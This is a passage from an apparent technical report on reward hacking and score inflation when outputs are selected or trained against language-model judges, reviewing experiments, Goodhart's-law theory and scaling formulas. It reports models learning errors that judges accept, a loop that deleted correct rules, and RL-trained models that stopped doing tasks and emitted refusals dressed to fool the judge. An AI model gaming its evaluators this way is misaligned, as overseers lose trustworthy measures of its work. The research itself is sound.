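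An exploit differs from a lucky error because offspring tend to inherit it. At 80% inheritance, the chance that all 10 offspring of the first carrier lose the exploit is about 1 in 10 million, so one discovery is almost always enough. If only 10% of offspring inherited it, a carrier would leave one carrier on average and none about 35% of the time. When the judge overrates an accidental combination of sentences, rewriting usually breaks up the combination, and the offspring's errors again average about zero. The method of rewriting also affects inheritance, since small edits preserve features that a complete rewrite would lose.

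Adaptive search can also find exploits that blind sampling would almost never find. Suppose an exploit needs three independent features, each present in 1 output in 100, so that all three occur together in 1 output in a million. If each feature alone raises the score enough to put an output among the best 10, the search can find them one at a time, generating roughly 100 candidates for each. If only the complete combination raises the score, adaptive search does no better than blind sampling.

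Reinforcement learning doesn't copy texts, but it makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Wahi represents this with an idealised formula that multiplies each output's original probability $p_0(i)$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its judge score $S_i$:

$$q(i) \propto p_0(i)\, e^{\lambda S_i}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. In the five-output example, the probability of the rarest output rises from 0.5% at the start to about 33% at $\lambda = 20$. The formula gives the end point of training under ideal conditions, not how long training would take to reach it.

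*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, also by Wahi, describes a loop that optimised prompts for reviewing contracts. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The loop arrived at a prompt that filled the explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary, although nothing in the earlier edits had pointed towards this preference. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

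In another case, a data error had labelled some contracts compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked the report wrong, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. These cases show that amplification happens in practice, but not how often. They come from one author's systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs.

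### Training a model against its own verdicts

Zhou measured amplification in much more detail, in the grade-school maths experiment used earlier to illustrate constant bias. In this form of self-play, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote and judged four answers to each training question. Zhou then trained it to make the answers it had accepted more likely than the ones it had rejected.

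After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions. The pass rate had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, but accuracy had barely changed (0.209 to 0.202), so the gain came from the pass/fail judge accepting more wrong answers. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, had risen from 0.651 to 0.906.

The model must have learned something general about which wrong answers the judge accepts, because selecting for lucky errors can't explain this increase. The test questions were new, and the test didn't involve picking the best of several answers. If the judge had accepted some training answers by luck, that luck would not have carried over to other questions.

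Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer assesses how plausible an answer looks, and that training made the model's errors more plausible. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were well structured but contained faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than before training, so length wasn't the explanation. Zhou does not isolate a single feature that the model learned.

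A control experiment suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. In it, when Zhou used the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded exact agreement with the correct answer, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01.

Whether this kind of training finds a judge's errors also seems to depend on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points without a significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no inflation. An evaluator who saw only one of those two could have concluded that the judge was safe to optimise against.

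### Why low accuracy leaves more room for inflation

The gap between pass rate and accuracy has a ceiling. Let $a$ be accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate, and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes $a(1-m)$ correct answers and $(1-a)f$ wrong ones. Subtracting accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

The inequality holds because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but we have to measure how close training comes to the ceiling. At the initial accuracy of 0.209, the ceiling on the gap is 0.791, and the gap in the main experiment reached 0.735.

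To keep accuracy this low, Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the same model reasoned step by step on a variant of the maths questions, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model's accuracy was 0.893 and the judge was slightly too strict, with a gap of −0.041.

This relationship matters in capability testing. Models fail most of their attempts at tasks near the limit of their abilities, so scores can be inflated most on the hardest tasks. A high score on those tasks would also cause the most concern.

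### Errors that transfer to other judges

An obvious remedy is to have a different model regrade the answers. Zhou tried this with judges not used in training. The table shows their false-positive rates on the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
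| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, with a rise of 25 percentage points for the judge used in training but only 9 for Llama. Some of what the model learned was therefore probably specific to its own family, but the rest worked on judges from other companies.

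The last row shows an ensemble that passes an answer only if judges from three families all accept it. If their errors had been independent, it would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. It accepted 55%, barely less than Llama alone. These figures come from the most favourable of three runs. Across all three, the ensemble's average false-positive rate rose from 43.6% to 65.1%.

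Using the ensemble as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that was not part of the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Optimising against the three judges had led the model towards errors that they shared with each other and with the fourth judge.

Zhou gives a theoretical reason for this. Suppose each judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as it looks more plausible, and all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. Then any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer will also accept the most plausible wrong answers. The proof depends on this shared plausibility, so a judge that reaches its answer another way can avoid the problem. False positives nearly disappeared when Zhou made the judge commit to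 its own answer first.

### Inflation without training

Zhou also found a growing gap in best-of-16 search, which involves no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 for a single program and by 0.588 for the program the judge selected from 16, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

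Zhou treats this as a replication of the self-play result, but it is weaker evidence for exploits. The search draws from a fixed model, so there is no amplification. A judge that makes random mistakes will also usually accept at least one of the 16 programs, even when all of them are wrong.

A separate test of programs from the same model gives better evidence of systematic error. Three judges all accepted the same wrong program 16.4% of the time, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, though, so some of the agreement may come from similarities between those two.

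The self-play effect may not be the same size in the models that evaluators test today. Zhou trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on grade-school maths, and the largest gaps appeared only when reasoning was suppressed. Several secondary experiments used just 128 test questions.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it scores an output might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions with no exact answer, such as requests for essays. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold" judge whose scores stood in for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained other models by reinforcement learning with the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

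Models trained against small judges that gave a score immediately eventually received close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither a penalty for drifting away from the original model nor detailed grading criteria written by the gold judge prevented it.

Other small judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning before giving a score. Models trained against these judges received high scores from the gold judge as well. Their gold scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. From the scores alone, one would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

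Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Every output they read declined the request and added text that made the refusal look correct to the judge. The slow rise followed by a fast one fits discovery followed by amplification, and Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models found an effective strategy after enough exploration.

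The exploit also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to the results of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

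The grading instructions told the gold judge to look for outputs written to obtain a high score, and Liu and colleagues revised the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

### Using one model as the truth about another

The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary outputs was a poor predictor of these results, because it is weak evidence of how they score the unusual outputs that a search finds. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Yet training against the first lowered gold scores, while training against the second raised them.

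Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have kept the gold scores from falling. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only to predict the gold scores, without copying the reasoning behind them, the models trained against those judges again had falling gold scores. A likely explanation is that the judges that copied the reasoning also copied some of the gold judge's weaknesses, so exploits found against the small judge also worked on the larger gold judge. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

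When an evaluator checks a judge against a stronger model, or gold judge, much lower scores from the stronger model on the selected outputs are good evidence of inflation. If the two models give similar scores, the outputs may be good, or both models may have the same weakness. In tests for harmful behaviour, for example, both might score a useless answer as dangerous. Afrin and Shihab's proof that judge scores can't reveal an error common to every judge also applies to a gold judge.

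Zhou's experiment had exact answers to compare with, so his figures show how large the mistake can be. The acceptance rates of Qwen3-14B, the largest judge, imply that it would have passed about 65% of all answers before training and about 80% afterwards. An evaluator who trusted its verdicts would have reported a gain of about 15 percentage points, though the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%.

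## How should score and true quality change as the search budget grows?

If the judge's errors are only noise, the top score and the winner's true value both rise more and more slowly as the search budget n grows. If the search can reach an exploit, the score starts to rise faster once n is large enough to find it, while the true value peaks and then falls. The contrast is easiest to see with n on a logarithmic axis.

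### The running example at four budgets

The table gives the expected results for the honest judge and for the exploit variant, in which 1 output in 1,000 scores 95 but has a true value of 30.

| n | Noise only: score | Noise only: true value | Noise only: inflation | With exploit: score | With exploit: true value | With exploit: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 55.8 | 49.7 | 6.1 |
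| 100 | 65.1 | 56.0 | 9.0 | 67.9 | 53.6 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 11.7 | 86.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| 10,000 | 78.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 65.0 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.)

The noise-only columns use the formulas for normal noise, with $\kappa_n$ equal to 1.539, 2.508, 3.241 and 3.852. At n = 10,000, the top score is 40 + 10 × 3.852 = 78.5, and the true value is 40 + 6.4 × 3.852 = 64.7.

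The exploit columns are averages over two kinds of search. A search over 1,000 outputs has a 63.2% chance of finding an exploit, and then the winner scores 95 and is worth 30. The other 36.8% of searches contain only ordinary outputs, so the noise-only figures apply to them:

$$\text{score} = 0.632 \times 95 + 0.368 \times 72.4 = 86.7$$

$$\text{true value} = 0.632 \times 30 + 0.368 \times 60.7 = 41.3$$

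At n = 10, the chance of finding an exploit is 1%, so the two judges are almost indistinguishable. By n = 10,000, nearly every search finds an exploit.

### How the curves differ

With noise only, each tenfold increase in budget adds less to the score than the last (9.7 points, then 7.3, then 6.1). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes the standard bound behind this slowdown: $\kappa_n$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ and approaches it for large n. Because this bound grows very slowly, doubling the 25-point lead the search has at n = 100 would take about 2 million candidates.

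With the exploit, the same tenfold increases add 12.1 points, then 18.8, then 8.3. The score rises faster as the budget approaches $1/p$, here 1,000, and levels off once almost every search selects an exploit. An evaluator would look for this bend in the judge scores.

The true value keeps rising if the noise is normal and independent of true value. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that this doesn't depend on how the true values themselves are distributed. With normal errors of variance $\sigma^2$,

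$$\frac{d}{ds}\,E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V \mid S = s)}{\sigma^2}$$

A variance can't be negative, so a higher score never means a lower expected true value. In the running example, the variance of true value among outputs with the same score is 23.04 and the error variance is 36. Their ratio, 0.64, is the judge's reliability.

With the exploit, the expected true value peaks at 53.6 when n is only about 90, far below the n at which the score bends. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 raises the winner's true value by about 1.5 points in searches that find no exploit. But it also raises the share of searches that find one from 9.5% to 18.1%, and each of those loses about 26 points, so the average true value falls by 1 point. Past about 1,100 candidates, the winner is on average worse than an output drawn at random.

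When true quality peaks, the expected judge score is only 2.6 points higher than it would be without the exploit. By the time the bend in the judge score is obvious, the search has already lost most of its gain in true quality.

The third curve, inflation, rises in both cases. It is more informative as a share of the winner's lead over the average output. With noise only, the share is 36% at every budget, because it equals one minus the reliability. With the exploit, it grows from 39% at n = 10 to 51%, 97% and 118% at larger budgets. A share above 100% means the winner's true value is below average.

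The exploit curve is smooth because it averages many searches whose scores jump at different budgets. As a single search adds candidates, its top score rises slowly until the first exploit appears. The score then jumps to 95, and the winner's true value drops, typically by about 30 points. At n = 1,000, the average score is 86.7, but 63% of searches reach 95 and the rest reach about 72.

### How adaptive search sharpens the bend

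Adaptive search can make the bend occur at a smaller search budget, as in the earlier example where it assembles an exploit by adding three features one at a time.

The average curve also becomes steeper when an exploit takes three steps to build, because the total of three waits varies less, relative to its mean, than a single wait. At half the average discovery budget, 39% of searches have found a one-step exploit, and at twice that budget 86% have. If the exploit takes three steps of equal average length, the figures are 19% and 94%.

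Once an adaptive search finds an exploit, amplification changes the whole batch as well as the winner. In the earlier four-round example, if the candidates without the exploit still average 40, the batch's average score rises from 40.6 to 44.4, then 75.2, then 84, while its average true value falls from 39.9 to 32. In blind sampling, the average candidate score stays at about 40.1 however long the search runs. Lucky errors don't cause a similar surge in an adaptive search, because offspring don't inherit them.

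### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value responds to this kind of selection. They used reward models, which are language models trained to give a higher score to whichever of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true value. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, usually with 90,000 comparisons. They then ran a search to maximise the proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

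They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs' distribution has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

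The second formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises almost linearly at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and then falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran a search with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's scores.

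The linear term has the shape expected from normal noise. For the four budgets in the running example, $\kappa_n$ is between 1.30 and 1.34 times $d$, so the noise-only true value is nearly linear in $d$, as in the best-of-n formula with $\beta = 0$.

Gao and colleagues similarly read the difference between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the turning term, $\beta$, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the search moves towards outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ in both kinds of search, and Gao and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness.

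The argument for this reading is that normal, independent noise can't make the gold score fall, so something else must have. The paper acknowledges that noise with a different distribution could have caused the fall. Its experiments did not vary the noise and the proxy's systematic flaws separately, so the split between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is an interpretation of the fit, not a measurement of two causes.

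They excluded adversarial Goodhart because they thought the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they noted that the formulas might break down for models that are. That is a narrow sense of "adversarial". This report's broader sense includes any search that reaches outputs the proxy systematically overrates, so much of what $\beta$ measures would fall under the adversarial explanation.

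A single rare exploit makes true quality turn down much more sharply than their formula predicts. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen to match the exploit variant's peak of 53.6 at n = 90, the formula gives a true value of about 52 at n = 1,000, where the exploit variant has already fallen to 41. One plausible reason the experiment's curves are gentler is that a reward model has many flaws of different sizes and frequencies, and averaging over many prompts blends their effects.

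The results for one prompt were much less regular. The prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. At both n = 100 and n = 1,000, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure errors that the gold model shares with the proxy.

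Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce both the gains and the losses. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because it grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. The difference in KL divergence therefore doesn't mean that adaptive search is safer at a given budget.

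In a smaller comparison, they searched outputs from models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from the search, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is weak evidence because it covers only two model sizes, but it suggests that inflation may depend more on the judge than on the model under test.

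### How a better judge moves the peak

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain at any n.

That peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in $M$, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992.

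Their theory also implies that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, $M$. Since KL in best-of-n is about $\ln n - 1$, the useful search budget grows roughly in proportion to $M$. An evaluator who prompts an off-the-shelf language model to grade has no such $M$ to count, so the only lesson that still applies is the general one that a better-informed judge allows a larger search before true value starts to fall.

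### Other possible shapes

With an imperfect judge, true value can peak as n grows, but it doesn't have to. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four cases: true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the budget where a rise turns into a fall the hacking threshold.

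To produce a threshold on purpose, they generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy match the true reward exactly except among its highest scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As the number of sampled responses, n, grew, true reward rose and then fell. Even when the mismatch affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule improved expected true reward by about 10% over best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. They also found peaks in true reward with proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

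Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true-value curve in best-of-n has at most one turning point. This is too general. Suppose that, besides the exploits, 1 output in a million in the running example scores 99 and really is worth 99. The expected true value then turns twice, rising to about 54, falling to about 31 at n = 10,000, and climbing to about 96 at n = 3 million.

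Gui and colleagues prove a version with the missing condition. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of outputs whose score is at quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ is the average at the 99th percentile. The winner's expected true value is then

$$E[V_w] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates on roughly the top $1/n$ of scores. The curve of true value against $n$ can't have more turning points than $Q$, so it has at most one if $Q$ has at most one.

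The discovery formula also explains why small searches miss rare flaws. If two judges differ only in which outputs fill the top share $\delta$ of their scores, the expected true values of their winners differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ (the formula with $\delta$ in place of $p$) times the range of true values.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same four shapes from a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. The top wrong answer catches up at roughly

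$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the judge's scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8 on correct answers, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12 on wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 23. If the standard deviation on wrong answers is 10, $n^\star$ is about 268,000. The formula is a rough approximation, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of scores on wrong answers. True value falls past this point even without an exploit, which is an exception to the simple rule that noise never makes true value fall.

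### Results at small budgets

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that the selected answers improved steadily as language-model judges chose from more candidates, up to 40. Two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 science and 200 medical questions. Two judges each scored every answer from 0 to 100 using criteria written for that question. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that took no part in the selection, then graded the selected answers.

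The selected answers received higher grades than a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and budget. The average gain rose from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40. If the noise is normal, the gain should grow in proportion to $\kappa_n$, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 2.16 for 40. Scaling up the 7.8-point gain gives 16.4 points at N = 40, close to the observed 17.2.

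A judge with only random errors would produce this result, but that doesn't rule out the adversarial explanation. The final grader was itself a language model, used the same criteria as the judges, and came from the same family as one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. If the judges and the grader overrate the same features, selection will raise the grades without an equal improvement in the answers. The budgets were also small, and a search over 40 answers has only a 3.9% chance of finding an exploit that appears in one of every 1,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues report the final grader's scores for the winners but not the judges' own, so the results don't show how much the judges' scores for the winners were inflated.

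Gui and colleagues compared scores with correct answers for 65 combinations of task and reward model, using a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all on the same programming task, the responses in the top eighth of scores were less accurate than average. With one reward model, accuracy on that task peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other four tasks showed no such failures, but a pool of 32 responses provides little evidence about flaws that occur less often than about once in 32.

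A separate experiment with 256 answers to each maths problem kept the answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input. When one reward model was given the question and the answer, its accuracy peaked at N = 64 and then barely changed. When it was given only the answer, its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6 percentage points by N = 256. Most of this fall disappeared when the input left out the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the unfamiliar format was probably part of the cause. A turning point measured with one grading set-up may therefore not hold for another, even with the same judge and the same outputs.

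## Can the shape of the curve alone show which explanation is right?

Usually it can't, because several causes can produce the same curve. A curve is therefore more useful for ruling causes out than for identifying one. The curve of true value against search budget rules out much more than the curve of judge scores does.

A fall in true value may come from noise rather than an exploit, so the curve alone may not show the cause. Normal noise that is independent of true value never causes a fall, but judge errors may be neither normal nor independent, and then noise can cause one.

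### A fall caused by noise

Suppose the judge in the running example has no exploits, but 1 time in 1,000 it misfires and returns a score of 95 regardless of the output. Its scores then have the same distribution as in the exploit variant, where 1 output in 1,000 scores 95. The only difference is that the outputs that receive a misfire are of average quality (40), while the exploit outputs are worth 30.

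| n | Judge score, either judge | True value with exploit | True value with misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.8 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 100 | 67.9 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 | 86.7 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| 10,000 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |

Both true-value curves rise, peak at a budget of roughly 100 and then fall. They differ clearly only at large budgets, where the misfire curve settles at the average of unselected outputs and the exploit curve goes below it.

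Misfires are a crude form of heavy-tailed error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what such error does in general. They write the score as $X + V$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an independent error, and ask what happens to $V$ among outputs scoring above a threshold $t$ as $t$ rises. If $X$ is heavy-tailed enough, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, then

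$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$$

Under extreme selection, the selected outputs are no better on average than outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Heavy enough" here means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.

They also proved a contrasting result for light-tailed error, where the chance of an error above $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above $t$, as with normal error. If $V$ also has no upper bound, the expected true value rises without limit.

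The difference comes from how outputs reach very high scores. Under normal noise, each extra point of error is much less likely than the one before, so a high score is more likely to come from a good output that needed a smaller error. Under heavy-tailed noise, an error of 60 points may be almost as likely as one of 50. A good output is then hardly more likely than a bad one to reach an extreme score, so such a score is little evidence of quality.

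Errors whose tails shrink at a constant rate, such as those with a Laplace distribution, fall between these cases. Gui and colleagues show that true value levels off with such errors. If the running example had Laplace error with the same standard deviation of 6, the winner's expected true value would never exceed about 55.1, whereas with normal error it passes 60 before n = 1,000.

The return to the average can be very slow. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates with errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value peaked and fell in every setting that used their main distribution of true values. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to the average there too. A curve that is still rising is therefore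 weak evidence about what happens at larger budgets.

### Do real judges have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and its scores were approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores were heavy-tailed. They also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's ordinary texts, but the chat model's probability of producing it was around $e^{-1340}$, so sampling would never produce it in practice.

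Kwa and colleagues infer from this that the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed probably came from dependence between error and true value, not from heavy tails. The inference is plausible but indirect, because they measured the tails of scores, not errors. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

A prompted judge that scores from 0 to 100 can't make an unlimited error, so its errors are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The misfire example shows that this limit offers little protection, because large errors can still dominate the top of the ranking if they are common enough, compared with real high quality, at the budget in use.

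### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses correlation to describe the same dependence on tails. It takes the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates by score and examines whether score and true value are still correlated within that group. Goodhart's law is *weak* if the correlation disappears, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

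With normal error, the correlation between judge score and true value among the top-scoring outputs shrinks towards zero so slowly that the effect has been described as "very weak", and average true value continues to rise as the score threshold rises. With exponential error and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and average true value stays constant. With power-law error, the correlation becomes negative. Outputs then need a large error to reach the top group, and a power-law error that large is likely to carry them well past the threshold. Poor outputs need larger errors, so they tend to overshoot further and rank above better ones.

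For power-law error, one suggested rough guide is that harm can begin once $\alpha$, the fraction of candidates kept, falls below $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between score and true value. A correlation of 0.99 gives a threshold of 14%, which best-of-n reaches with about seven candidates. Few judges have a correlation that high, so if their errors followed a power law, selection would start to do harm almost immediately.

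Even in this strong form, true value in the power-law example falls from its peak only to the average it would have without selection.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of true value and changes the definitions. "Strong" now means that true value falls to its minimum, and "weak" means that it stays below some level short of its maximum. The paper adds a "benign" form, in which the correlation disappears but true value still reaches its maximum. The independent power-law example is strong under the 2024 definitions and weak under the 2025 ones, so the labels are ambiguous without a year.

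### A lower limit under independent error

The end points in these examples suggest that in best-of-n with independent error, the winner's expected true value can't fall below the average without selection, however heavy the tails are. The derivation below is this report's own, though its final step is a standard inequality.

Let $F(s)$ be the share of outputs that score below $s$. An output with true value $v$ and error $e$ wins if the other $n-1$ outputs all score lower, which has probability $F(v+e)^{n-1}$. Averaging over the error gives the chance that an output of true value $v$ wins:

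$$q(v) = E\left[F(v+e)^{n-1}\right]$$

A higher $v$ raises the score for every possible error, and $F$ never decreases, so $q(v)$ never decreases either. Because the error is independent of true value, the same errors are averaged at every $v$. Each of the $n$ outputs wins with probability $1/n$ overall, so the winner's expected true value is

$$E[V_w] = n\,E[V q(V)] = E[V] + n\,\mathrm{Cov}(V, q(V)) \;\ge\; E[V]$$

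The last step holds because a quantity can't have a negative covariance with a non-decreasing function of itself (Chebyshev's association inequality). The argument works for any shape of error distribution and any n, even when ties are broken at random. It also covers the misfiring judge, because a better output is never less likely to win than a worse one.

A fall below the average therefore rules out independent noise, however extreme, as the explanation. Gui and colleagues found such falls in real data, on the programming task where selecting by any of three reward models' scores lowered accuracy from the start. For all three, limiting the budget improved accuracy on held-out data, so the falls are unlikely to be due to chance.

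One below-average winner proves nothing, because about half of all winners would be below average under catastrophic Goodhart. The evaluator therefore has to average over several searches. In the running example, unselected outputs have a standard deviation of 8, so under catastrophic Goodhart the average true value of the winners of ten separate searches would have a standard error of about 2.5. An average of 30 would be four standard errors below the limit of 40.

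A judge can have exploits even if the curve stays above the limit. In the exploit variant, the average true value is still just above 40 at n = 1,000, when most searches already select an exploit. If exploit outputs were worth 45 instead of 30, the curve would peak, fall and settle at 45, and comparing it with the limit would never reveal the exploits.

The limit also doesn't apply to adaptive search. Accepting harmful rewrites because they got lucky scores, as in Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, can lower true value below its starting point. The limit doesn't apply to outputs pooled from several configurations either, if the judge is noisier or more lenient on the worse configurations. In that case, the evaluator would have to compare each configuration's winners with that configuration's own average.

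### Errors that depend on true value

The curve can fall below the average without exploits. Such a fall shows that worse outputs clear some score threshold more often than better ones. Noise can cause this if it is larger on bad outputs, even if it averages zero at every level of quality.

Gui and colleagues prove this for normal noise whose standard deviation varies with true value. As n grows, the winner's true value approaches whichever level has the noisiest grades, so selection ends with bad outputs if their grades are the noisiest. In their simulations, true values ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7 and averaged zero. The largest fall from the peak was 1.94 by n = 512, which took the winner's true value below the average. In one of the cases that failed, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

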